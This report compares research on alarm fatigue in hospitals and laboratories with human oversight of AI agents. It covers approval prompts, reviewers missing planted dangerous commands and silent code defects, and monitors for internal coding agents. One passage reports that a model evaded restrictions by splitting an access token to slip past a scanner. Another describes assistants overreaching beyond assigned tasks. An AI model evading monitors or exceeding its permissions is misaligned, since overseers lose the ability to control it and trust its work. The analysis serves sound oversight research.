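The difference in analysis could explain much of the disagreement. The 2015 sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for the characteristics of nurses and patients. A child whose monitor goes off constantly may have a nurse with too much to do, or a loose sensor that the nurse already knows about, and either would slow the response without any alarm fatigue. The 2017 analysis adjusted for several such factors together. The choice of patients may also have contributed. In 2015 the researchers first approached nurses whose patients were in the top quarter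 for alarms, and half the sessions took place in intensive care, so the study may have found an effect that occurs only with very heavy exposure.

Another possibility is that the nurses in the 2017 study had already learned from months on the ward how rarely an alarm was important, so they learned little from hearing more. Only 0.4% of alarms were actionable, so a nurse who had heard 20 alarms in two hours and one who had heard 80 had probably both heard none that mattered. The effect of an earlier alarm that did need intervention fits this explanation. In 2015, Bonafide and colleagues suspected that such an alarm would make nurses answer the same patient's later alarms faster, but they had too few cases to test it. In 2017, the response time after one was about half as long. However, these patients may simply have been sicker, and nurses may have watched them more closely for that reason.

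In the 2017 study, nurses answered the 50 actionable alarms in less than a minute on average. According to the hospital's summary, the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. If so, the median of 10 minutes across all alarms exaggerates the danger, because the long waits were mostly for alarms that needed no response. However, 50 alarms is a small sample, and the definition of "actionable" may bias the average toward fast responses. An alarm counts as actionable when a nurse arrives quickly and gives treatment, but a problem that passes before anyone arrives may leave little evidence that it needed treatment.

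### Three explanations for a slow response

People who work with alarms describe at least three reasons for ignoring them. The first is learned distrust, in which people discover that most alarms are false and act accordingly. In interviews at Swedish emergency departments for *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), a nurse cited the boy who cried wolf, explaining that after many alarms about nothing, staff assume the next one is nothing too. The second reason is lack of time. Others in the same interviews said that staff ignored alarms because they were busy with other tasks. The third is habituation, in which a repeated signal attracts less attention whatever it means. An intensive-care nurse in China, interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue in intensive care* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025),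 said that "you kind of become immune to the alarm sounds".

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Responses get worse when | Responses recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | A smaller share of alarms is real, even if alarms are few | People see more real alarms, or other proof that the alarms have improved |
| Lack of time | Alarms or other tasks increase, even if most alarms are real | The workload falls |
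| Habituation | The same signal repeats, even if it is usually right and people have time | The signal changes, or stops for a while |

These explanations also call for different remedies. A more precise alarm should reduce distrust, fewer alarms or more staff should give people more time to respond, and a new sound or layout should counter habituation. An operator who picks the wrong explanation could spend a lot on a remedy that does not work.

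Hospital studies rarely separate the three explanations, because an unreliable monitor usually also goes off often and makes the same noise each time. Eighty nonactionable alarms in two hours could make a nurse distrust the monitor, take up the nurse's time and dull the nurse's attention to the sound, so the 2015 result is consistent with all three. The 2017 results are only slightly more specific. Nurses with one patient responded faster, which suggests that lack of time slows responses, but hospitals tend to give a nurse a single patient when that patient is very ill, which could also explain the difference. The slowing over a shift could be due to habituation or tiredness. Telling the explanations apart requires changing one condition while controlling the others, which is much easier in a laboratory.

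### How precision affects the response

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the percentage of alarms they expected to be true. Psychologists call this probability matching, or response matching. The other 10% answered either all the alarms or none.

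Response matching is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If a share q of alarms is real and a person answers the same share at random, then

share of correct decisions = q² + (1 − q)²

With q = 25%, this gives 62.5%. Ignoring every alarm would give 75%, and answering every alarm would at least catch all the real events. Someone who matches misses three quarters of the real events and still answers many false alarms.

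*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments that tested a wider range of precision, with 256 participants monitoring a simulated chemical plant. As each container passed a control station, a detector showed a green light if the contents seemed acceptable and a red light if they did not. The participant had five seconds to send the container back for reworking or let it pass, while also solving arithmetic problems. In every group, the detector caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faults were, so precision ranged from 10% in one group to 90% in another.

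Participants in the first experiment could not check whether an alarm was right. By the second half, the group whose alarms were right 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while the groups whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time answered nearly all of theirs. Psychologists call the neglect of alarms after many false ones the cry-wolf effect, and Manzey and colleagues cite Breznitz (1984) for it.

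This experiment can separate distrust from the other explanations because the group with less precise alarms also received fewer of them. Based on the detector's error rates, the group with 10% precision received about 42 alarms per 100 containers, and the group with 90% precision about 73. If a lack of time or habituation to the red light had determined the responses, people who saw more red lights should have answered a smaller share of them, but they answered a much larger share. The group with low precision had more false alarms (about 38 per 100 containers, compared with seven) as well as a larger share of them, so people might keep track of either the number or the share.

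The averages in the first experiment looked like response matching, but individual participants used different strategies. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all. Those who answered some tended to answer more than matching would predict. At 30% precision they answered 47%, although with so few people the difference could have been chance. A manager who knew only that a team answered half its alarms could not tell whether everyone answered half or half the team had stopped answering.

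The results also differ on how common matching is. Most of Bliss and colleagues' participants matched, whereas most participants in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment either answered at least 90% of their alarms or ignored at least 90% of them. Manzey and colleagues had given people 100 practice decisions with feedback, told them the detector's exact record and paid them for correct decisions, all of which would have made the best strategy easier to find.

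Response times also depend on precision. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment from *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) in which people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, but clearly more slowly when only 25% were. Precision may therefore have little effect until it falls below some level, which probably depends on what people stand to lose.

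### When ignoring alarms makes sense

Suppose that answering a false alarm costs C and ignoring a real one costs L. If a share q of alarms is real, and nothing shows which ones, answering is the better choice when

q·L > (1 − q)·C, that is, when q > C / (C + L)

The chemical-plant experiment deducted two points for either a missed fault or a needless response. When C and L are equal, the formula favors ignoring alarms if fewer than half are real, so the 16 people who ignored nearly all their alarms did what the payment scheme rewarded. Ignoring alarms also left them more time for arithmetic. If a missed fault had lost them 50 times as many points as a needless response, answering alarms would have been worthwhile even if only 2% were real.

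Ignoring alarms can therefore be rational for the person and still be bad for safety, as Manzey and colleagues observe. They recommend requiring operators to respond every time when nobody can check an alarm and a miss would be disastrous, as airlines do with warnings of a midair collision. The formula also shows how an organization and its staff can come into conflict, because a missed alarm may seriously harm the organization while the person on duty mainly notices the interruptions.

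### Checking an alarm before acting on it

Most people who receive alarms can investigate before they act. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 80 participants could open a display that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. The check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when alarms had 10% precision, participants checked most of them, and nobody ignored more than 90%. Groups whose alarms had 10% and 30% precision made the correct decision on 98% and 95% of alarms, respectively, compared with 82% and 87% for groups whose alarms had 70% and 90% precision. The groups with more precise alarms did worse because they often acted without checking.

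The checks took time from the other task. In the groups with precision of 50% or less, participants completed about 61 arithmetic orders per block, compared with about 75 when checking had been impossible. They also checked more often than the best score required. When precision is either 10% or 90%, the better guess about whether an alarm is true will be right nine times in 10. Yet people accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container far more readily than a 10% risk of letting a faulty one through.

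In a third experiment, each check took longer, about 14 seconds. Participants checked slightly less, but the pattern stayed the same, and only three of 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth, checks were as quick as in the second, but participants had an additional task. The group with 10% precision now ignored far more alarms, and three of its 12 members ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

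Distrust therefore does little harm when people have spare time, because they check even alarms they expect to be false. Under time pressure, they save time on the alarms they trust least. The situation of an engineer who opens the flagged tasks after a drift alarm is more like the second experiment than the first, which is encouraging. But reading several long task records takes far longer than 14 seconds, and the engineer usually has other work.

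Each block of 100 decisions lasted about 13 minutes, so the experiments cannot show how such behavior develops over months. The lowest alarm precision tested was 10%. Participants were students running a simulated plant, where they lost points for mistakes and nobody could be hurt.

### Trusting an alarm when it is silent

An alarm can also affect what people do while it is silent. Manzey and colleagues use a distinction proposed by the psychologist Joachim Meyer. Compliance means acting on an alarm when it goes off, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. An engineer complies with a drift alarm by investigating the agent, and relies on the alarm by not inspecting the agent's work while the alarm is silent.

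Meyer proposed that false alarms mainly reduce compliance (acting when there is an alarm) and misses mainly reduce reliance (taking no action when there is none). In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a green light meant no alarm. Participants let nearly every container with a green light pass as long as at least 86% of green lights were correct, however many false alarms they had received. In the group where only 41% were correct, two people eventually reworked more than 90% of the containers with a green light.

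A few misses reduced participants' reliance on green lights more when they could check for themselves. In the second experiment, they checked almost no green lights when 98% were correct, but about 40% of them when 93% were correct. In the fourth experiment, where participants also had the additional task, the same fall in accuracy raised the share they checked to only about 9%.

Manzey and colleagues interpret their results as support for Meyer's proposal. They also cite contrary work, including a 2007 study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. They acknowledge that their own design was not well suited to settling this. Making faults rarer produced more false alarms but also fewer misses, so the groups with the most false alarms also had the most reason to trust the system when it was silent. This would have made any reduction in reliance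 caused by false alarms hard to detect.

Operators may rely too much on a drift alarm because drift is so rare. If each of the fleet's six drifts a year lasted 10 days, 99.9% of agent-days would have no drift. A detector that had stopped working would never raise an alarm and would still be right almost all the time, so daily experience would give the operator no reason to suspect a fault.

### Repeated alerts in clinical software

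Another kind of alert appears on screen while a doctor is working on a patient's record. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used 3.5 years of records to test competing explanations of why doctors and nurse practitioners dismiss most of these alerts. The 112 clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the warnings.

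The researchers compared "cognitive overload" with "desensitization", which corresponds to habituation. They included both the amount of work and the share of uninformative alerts in overload, so it combines a lack of time with something close to distrust. They could not judge the value of more than a million alerts individually, so they treated repeats for the same patient in the same year as probably uninformative.

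The clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per visit. They also became 10% less likely to accept one with each five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. At that rate, a clinician whose reminders were 40% repeats would be about a third less likely to accept one than a clinician whose reminders were 20% repeats.

The effect of additional reminders could come from a lack of time. A clinician with time for only one reminder per visit would accept half of them when there were two and a third when there were three, without having learned to distrust any. However, clinicians with more patients or more visits in a year were no less likely to accept an alert, and Ancker and colleagues conclude that workload itself had no effect. Annual totals are a crude measure of time pressure, though, because they do not record how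 rushed each visit was.

The effect of repeats looks more like learning. Clinicians dismissed 88% of later reminders for the same patient if they had dismissed the first one, and 52% if they had accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Pure habituation to the message would not depend so heavily on the first decision. Clinicians seem to have remembered their judgment or reached the same one again, and often they were probably right. The study did not assess which dismissals were mistakes, so a higher acceptance rate might not have meant better care.

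Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by following six newly introduced reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians became habituated through repetition, acceptance should have peaked early and then fallen. This happened with only one reminder, which was for flu vaccinations in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are a small sample, and clinicians who already received thousands of similar messages a year may have been habituated before the new reminders appeared.

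In a trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors did respond less over time to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial. Their response rate fell from about 50% at first to 35% after 36 weeks. Habituation would explain this decline, but so would distrust if the doctors had found that few of the patients were suitable. A clearer test would keep the share of useful alerts constant and change the message's appearance halfway through. The response rate should then recover if habituation caused the decline, but not if distrust did.

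Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept the same drug alerts, and the difference remained after adjustment for how complex the patients' conditions were. The researchers suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have had less training in pharmacology. An alarm that helps one team may therefore be of little use to another that already knows more about the subject.

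### Judging which alarms matter

Experienced staff respond differently to different alarms, which makes response times difficult to interpret. *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) recorded almost 6,000 critical alarms from 10 newborns in private intensive-care rooms. A nurse arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms that sounded when no nurse was in the room. Yet most of the 56 nurses who answered a questionnaire considered critical alarms clinically relevant.

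Nurses could believe this and still not respond, because most alarms ended by themselves. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, and when nurses came within 90 seconds, they took a median of 55 seconds. They looked at their handheld devices first and considered what they knew about the child. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Nurses answered 12% and 14% of alarms from two infants with chronic lung disease, and 18% and 20% of alarms from two with serious infections.

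Waiting is thus a way to check an alarm with almost no effort, provided that false alarms clear and real ones persist. This can also work for drift alarms, since a chance cluster of flagged tasks soon passes while a real drift continues. But waiting delays the response when the drift is real. Waiting a day before opening the flagged tasks may do little harm if the drift is mild, but a lot if the agent is sending money to the wrong people.

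People need information to make such judgments. For *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 nurses and five nurse managers. Most said that how quickly they responded depended on the alarm's possible consequences. They complained about devices with inaccurate alarm levels and sounds that they could not tell apart. The text message in Philadelphia had the same fault, because nurses could not tell from the word "monitor" whether a sensor was loose or a heart was failing.

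Johansson and colleagues analyzed 396,011 alarms from two months in the emergency departments of three Swedish hospitals, where alarms had clear severity levels. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe clinical alarms after 132 seconds. The reported rates imply that 100 more alarms an hour would add about 0.8 seconds to the confirmation time for a severe alarm and 21 seconds for a less severe one. Confirming an alarm may take only a button press, so these times do not show how soon someone examined the patient. Johansson and colleagues also could not measure how many alarms were false.

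Their interviews also raise a problem unrelated to precision. More people hearing an alarm does not guarantee a faster response. Whole teams could hear the alarms, but nobody was clearly responsible for answering them. One physician explained that an assistant nurse or a physician might not react "because they think it's someone else problem".

### Fatigue that people report

Much recent research measures how tired of alarms nurses say they feel rather than how fast they respond. Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, surveyed 216 nurses with a questionnaire that scores alarm fatigue from 0 to 52. The average was 27.6 among nurses who said fewer than 30% of their alarms were nonactionable, and 35.4 among those who put the share above 70%. In the same survey, 56% said false alarms had reduced their trust, and 66% said they turned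 off or muted alarms that kept sounding.

This pattern is consistent with learned distrust, but the evidence is weak because each nurse supplied both numbers, and a nurse exhausted by alarms may remember more of them as pointless. Feeling fatigued is also different from responding poorly. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, a participant said of the hospital's ineffective alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A survey would record this person as free of fatigue, even though the alerts had no effect. To learn whether drift alarms work, operators should record when people first act on them, because satisfaction scores could improve even after everyone has started ignoring the alarms.

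Zhu and colleagues' interviews with 27 intensive-care nurses suggest that responses to alarms also change with experience. New nurses sometimes failed to notice an alarm beside them, or stopped what they were doing for every alarm because they could not tell which were urgent. With practice they learned to recognize the source and urgency by sound and color. Overload could undo this progress, and some nurses then ignored alarms, skipped steps or turned off a measurement to prevent it from setting off an alarm. The nurses with less than a year's experience in the 2017 video study may have responded faster partly because they could not judge which alarms could wait.

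*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. The negative effects included interruptions and extra work as well as slower responses, so the count does not measure how often alarm fatigue occurs.

### The number of alarms and their precision

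A team can reduce the number of alarms without making them more precise. Suppose it receives 100 alarms a week, of which 10 are real. If it removes half of them at random, about five of the remaining 50 are real, so people have more time for each alarm but no more reason to believe it. If it instead removes 50 false alarms, all 10 real ones remain and precision doubles to 20%. People's responses should improve in both cases if the problem was lack of time, but only in the second if it was distrust.

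This distinction may explain a result from one hospital. Medical Xpress (2017) reported a conference study in which alarms fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour but response time did not improve. Staff who distrust alarms would have no reason to respond faster if the remaining alarms were no more likely to be real.

Ancker and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which each additional public health message per week reduced by 41% the odds that people could recall a message's content. This is evidence that the number of alarms matters by itself, although the trial tested only memory, which is one part of a response. Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the number of clinical alerts and the share that doctors dismissed. The evidence that precision matters is more consistent, at least in the laboratory, where people answered a larger share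 of alarms when precision was higher, even though they received more of them.

For drift alarms, low precision is probably a greater concern than the number of alarms. The nurses in Philadelphia heard more than 20 alarms an hour. Even with the loosest threshold in the fleet example, the operator would receive 206 alarms a year, fewer than one per working day. At that rate the operator has little chance to become habituated, and the alarms take up much less of the day, though each may take longer to investigate. But only 3% of them would be real, far below the lowest precision that Manzey and colleagues tested.

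An engineer would have few chances to learn that the alarms were worth answering. If real and false alarms came in random order, a new engineer would have a more than 20% chance of seeing 50 false alarms, about three months' worth, before the first real one. With the stricter threshold that allows 12 false alarms a year, a third of the alarms would be real, and the chance that the first 10 were all false would be below 2%.

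## How people respond when they supervise AI agents

A coding agent may ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. People who work with these agents spend much of their time answering such requests, and a busy user can get hundreds a day. As with hospital alarms, most are harmless. In 2026, several research groups and companies measured how well people notice the few that are dangerous.

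### One dangerous command per session

The largest study appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automatic classifier would take over most approvals in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

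Testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it let through. Using both in sequence would therefore have raised the share caught from 89% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop looks like alarm fatigue, but it accounts for little of the overall result, because testers approved five out of six dangerous commands even early on. If they had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 36 more.

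The low starting point may be partly due to rarity, since each tester encountered only one dangerous command. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, a 2026 experiment on image labeling, found that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer.

### Weaknesses of the tester study

Anthropic built the classifier that did well, and it was justifying a change to its own product. Anthropic did not list the commands or say who chose them in its account. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how much harmless work the testers or the classifier would have stopped. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

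The testers also had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and a command that would wipe out a company's files does no harm in a test environment. Working developers seem to be less cautious in such environments too. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82% said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers' 13.6% catch rate may therefore underestimate how well developers protect their own systems. But even at three times that rate, developers would catch only 41%, less than half the classifier's share.

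The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence of fatigue, because Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. If it appeared after a fixed time, people who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then than people who read each one. Suppose careful testers catch 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 5% throughout the session. If careful testers make up four fifths of those who see the command early and none of those who see it after 50 prompts, the rate falls from 17% to 5% without anyone getting tired. Anthropic also does not report the group sizes behind the two rates.

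Better evidence on this point is scarce. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, but left measuring this effect in real people for future work.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. However, users chose their own mode, and those working on the most sensitive systems may have been the most likely to keep manual approval.

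### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many of them approve by reflex. Its earlier figure was 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because most prompts deserve approval. Let b be the share of prompts that are dangerous, d the share of those that the user catches, and f the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses for other reasons, such as preferring a different method. Then

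approval rate = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − d)

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the user refuses 3% of the harmless ones. The user would approve 96.9% of prompts if they caught every dangerous command and 97.0% if they caught none. The approval rate barely depends on how many dangerous commands the user catches, whereas a planted command measures d directly.

The rejected plans show that users do object, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Someone may reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way, but they rarely have that reason to refuse a command that lists files.

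Users may also save their attention for prompts that seem risky. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. But 77% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Users who do this could approve nearly everything and still stop most dangerous commands. The tester study gives reason to doubt this, since most testers approved a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. A third of the practitioners admitted they had become less careful over time.

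Many users have set up Claude Code to prompt them less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command for a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Such a rule lets a script that deletes a database run without a prompt, just like one that sorts a list. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off. The 97% figure excludes anything that runs without a prompt.

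*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same cases, the prompt did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Because the paper examined only reports of damage, it does not show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

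People who give up approval prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also set limits in advance, plan the work with the agent, watch it as it runs and review the result.

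### Reviewing finished work

People also have difficulty reviewing an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

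Participants readily found the defects that a failed check pointed to, but they resolved only 28 of 71 (39%) silent defects, which no failed check pointed to. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

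Programming skill seemed to help. The six beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible one, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is based on only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The nurses who answered faster after an alarm that had needed intervention may have reacted similarly.

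People can also study an agent's steps and still accept a wrong result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged answers that an agent had found on the web. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers when a flowchart showed what the agent had done, and 65% when a list showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. The displays came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain part of the difference.

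Preventing an agent's bad actions may be easier than getting people to correct them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Strategies built around a plan reduced how often the agent did something problematic, but people's success in stopping such actions once they were visible did not improve as much.

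### Fewer prompts, and prompts that are more often right

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) varied how many approval prompts people received. The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions were overreach: they went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other 10 to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

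| Who decides | Prompts per person | Share of prompts about overreach | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18 | 39% | 60% |
| A model first, then the user | 10 | 70% | 54% |
| The user's own rules first | 10.9 | 52% | 40% |

The model's screening cut the prompts by almost half and made them much more precise, yet people blocked no more overreach than when they answered every prompt. With groups of 34 and 44 people, the six-point difference could easily be chance, so this is weak evidence against the idea that precision improves responses. The simulated day also took only a few minutes, which left little time for people to tire or to learn how precise the prompts were.

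Participants may also have welcomed some of the overreach, so an approval was not necessarily a mistake. Of those who reviewed every action themselves, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling. Participants also did not always keep to preferences they had stated in advance. People with rules approved 24 of the 56 prompts about overreach that they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

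Participants' own rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 81% of them and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

All groups did far better than Anthropic's testers, who faced a single dangerous command in a coding session. The groups' prompts were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. People who expect to refuse something every few prompts have more reason to keep reading each one.

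### Code reviewers over seven months

These experiments are too short to show what happens to people who supervise agents for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

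Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. Better code would explain the approvals and the comments equally well, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to comment on. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which is evidence against a general decline in standards but not against better agents. The wait could have grown because reviewers had more work or because they left the agents' submissions until last. To tell habituation from justified trust, researchers would need to know how many defects the reviewers let through.

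### How a drift alarm differs from an approval prompt

When an agent shows an approval prompt, it waits for an answer before running a single command. A drift alarm reports a pattern across many finished tasks, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. Someone who wants to get on with the job can approve the prompt to get past it, but can ignore a drift alarm without even opening it.

The decline over 50 prompts is the finding least likely to apply to drift alarms. With 12 false alarms and six real drifts a year, the fleet's engineer would take almost three years to see 50 alarms, and their attention could recover in the weeks between alarms.

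The difficulty of judging an agent's work applies more directly, because an engineer who opens the flagged tasks has to recognize what is wrong in work that may look complete and sensible. Participants in the review experiments missed many errors in such work. The alarm does warn the engineer that something may be wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that a failed check made defects easy to find. But their failed checks were always right and came with a comment that identified the problem. A drift alarm that is usually false and shows only that a rate has risen helps much less.

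### Alerts that reach people rarely

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents is closer to a drift alarm in that it rarely calls on a person. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that reads an agent's messages, tool calls and written reasoning within 30 minutes of a session ending. The monitor assigns a severity level and sends suspicious cases to a human team. In five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories, the full records of what agents did. About 1,000 led to moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

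This comes to six or seven moderate alerts a day, or fewer than one for every 20,000 trajectories. If each took half an hour to investigate, they would occupy a little over half of one full-time job. A monitor can therefore cover a very large volume of work without overwhelming its reviewers. The 30-minute figure for the monitor's speed does not include the reviewers' response time. Readers also cannot calculate the monitor's precision from the alert count, because OpenAI has not said how many alerts came from tests or how many of the rest needed action.

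The miss rate also can't be calculated from these figures, because they don't include the number of real problems that the monitor failed to flag. A monitor that overlooked most problems would also produce few alerts. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor may miss subtle problems. The number of reports also matters, because if there were 20, the monitor could have caught them all and still have a miss rate of about 14% for problems of that kind. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure misses in real traffic. The monitor scored perfectly on a test with planted sabotage, but the company considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

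OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that an internal model evaded its restrictions through steps that could each look acceptable alone. In one case, the model split an access token in two so that a scanner would not recognize it. OpenAI's new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions while the agent is working. It can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

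The agent then stays stopped until someone answers the alert, so a slow response delays the work but does not prolong the harm. The person who decides whether to resume is still the one waiting for the result, who has a reason to continue. OpenAI made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. It has not published how many sessions the system paused or how often users resumed one that should have stayed stopped.

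## Choosing a threshold when frequent false alarms slow the response

People may learn to ignore a drift alarm that is often false, so the best threshold depends on the person responding to the alarm as well as on the detector.

### The detector and the person as one system

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied this problem for factories, cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where software monitors a process and alerts a human operator. They modeled the software and operator as a single detection system. The software decides from noisy measurements whether to raise an alert. The operator then examines data that partly overlap with the software's, confirms or rejects the alert, and acts. Sorkin and Woods showed that the pair does not perform best at the threshold designers usually chose, which gave the software alone the best balance of detections and false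 alarms. The pair's performance depends strongly on how the operator monitors, and adjusting the software to the operator's workload can bring large gains.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose software makes 10,000 checks, 10 of which coincide with a real problem, and missing a problem costs 200 times as much as a needless intervention. For software that acts alone, Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule. The software should intervene when its measurements are at least β times as likely with a problem as without one, where

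β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

and p is the share of checks with a real problem. Here β is 999 × 1/200, or about 5. Suppose this rule produces the loose setting in the table, while the strict setting demands stronger evidence. In the last two columns, the alarms go to a person who has time to check 30 of them, picks those at random and judges each one correctly. Checking a false alarm costs as much as a needless intervention.

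| Setting | Problems the software detects | False alarms | Cost if the software acts alone | Problems the person finds | Cost with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 9.5 | 200 | 300 | 1.4 | 1,760 |
| Strict | 8 | 20 | 420 | 8 | 420 |

The loose setting is better for the software alone, but with a person checking the alarms, the strict setting finds almost six times as many problems because the person has time to check every alarm.

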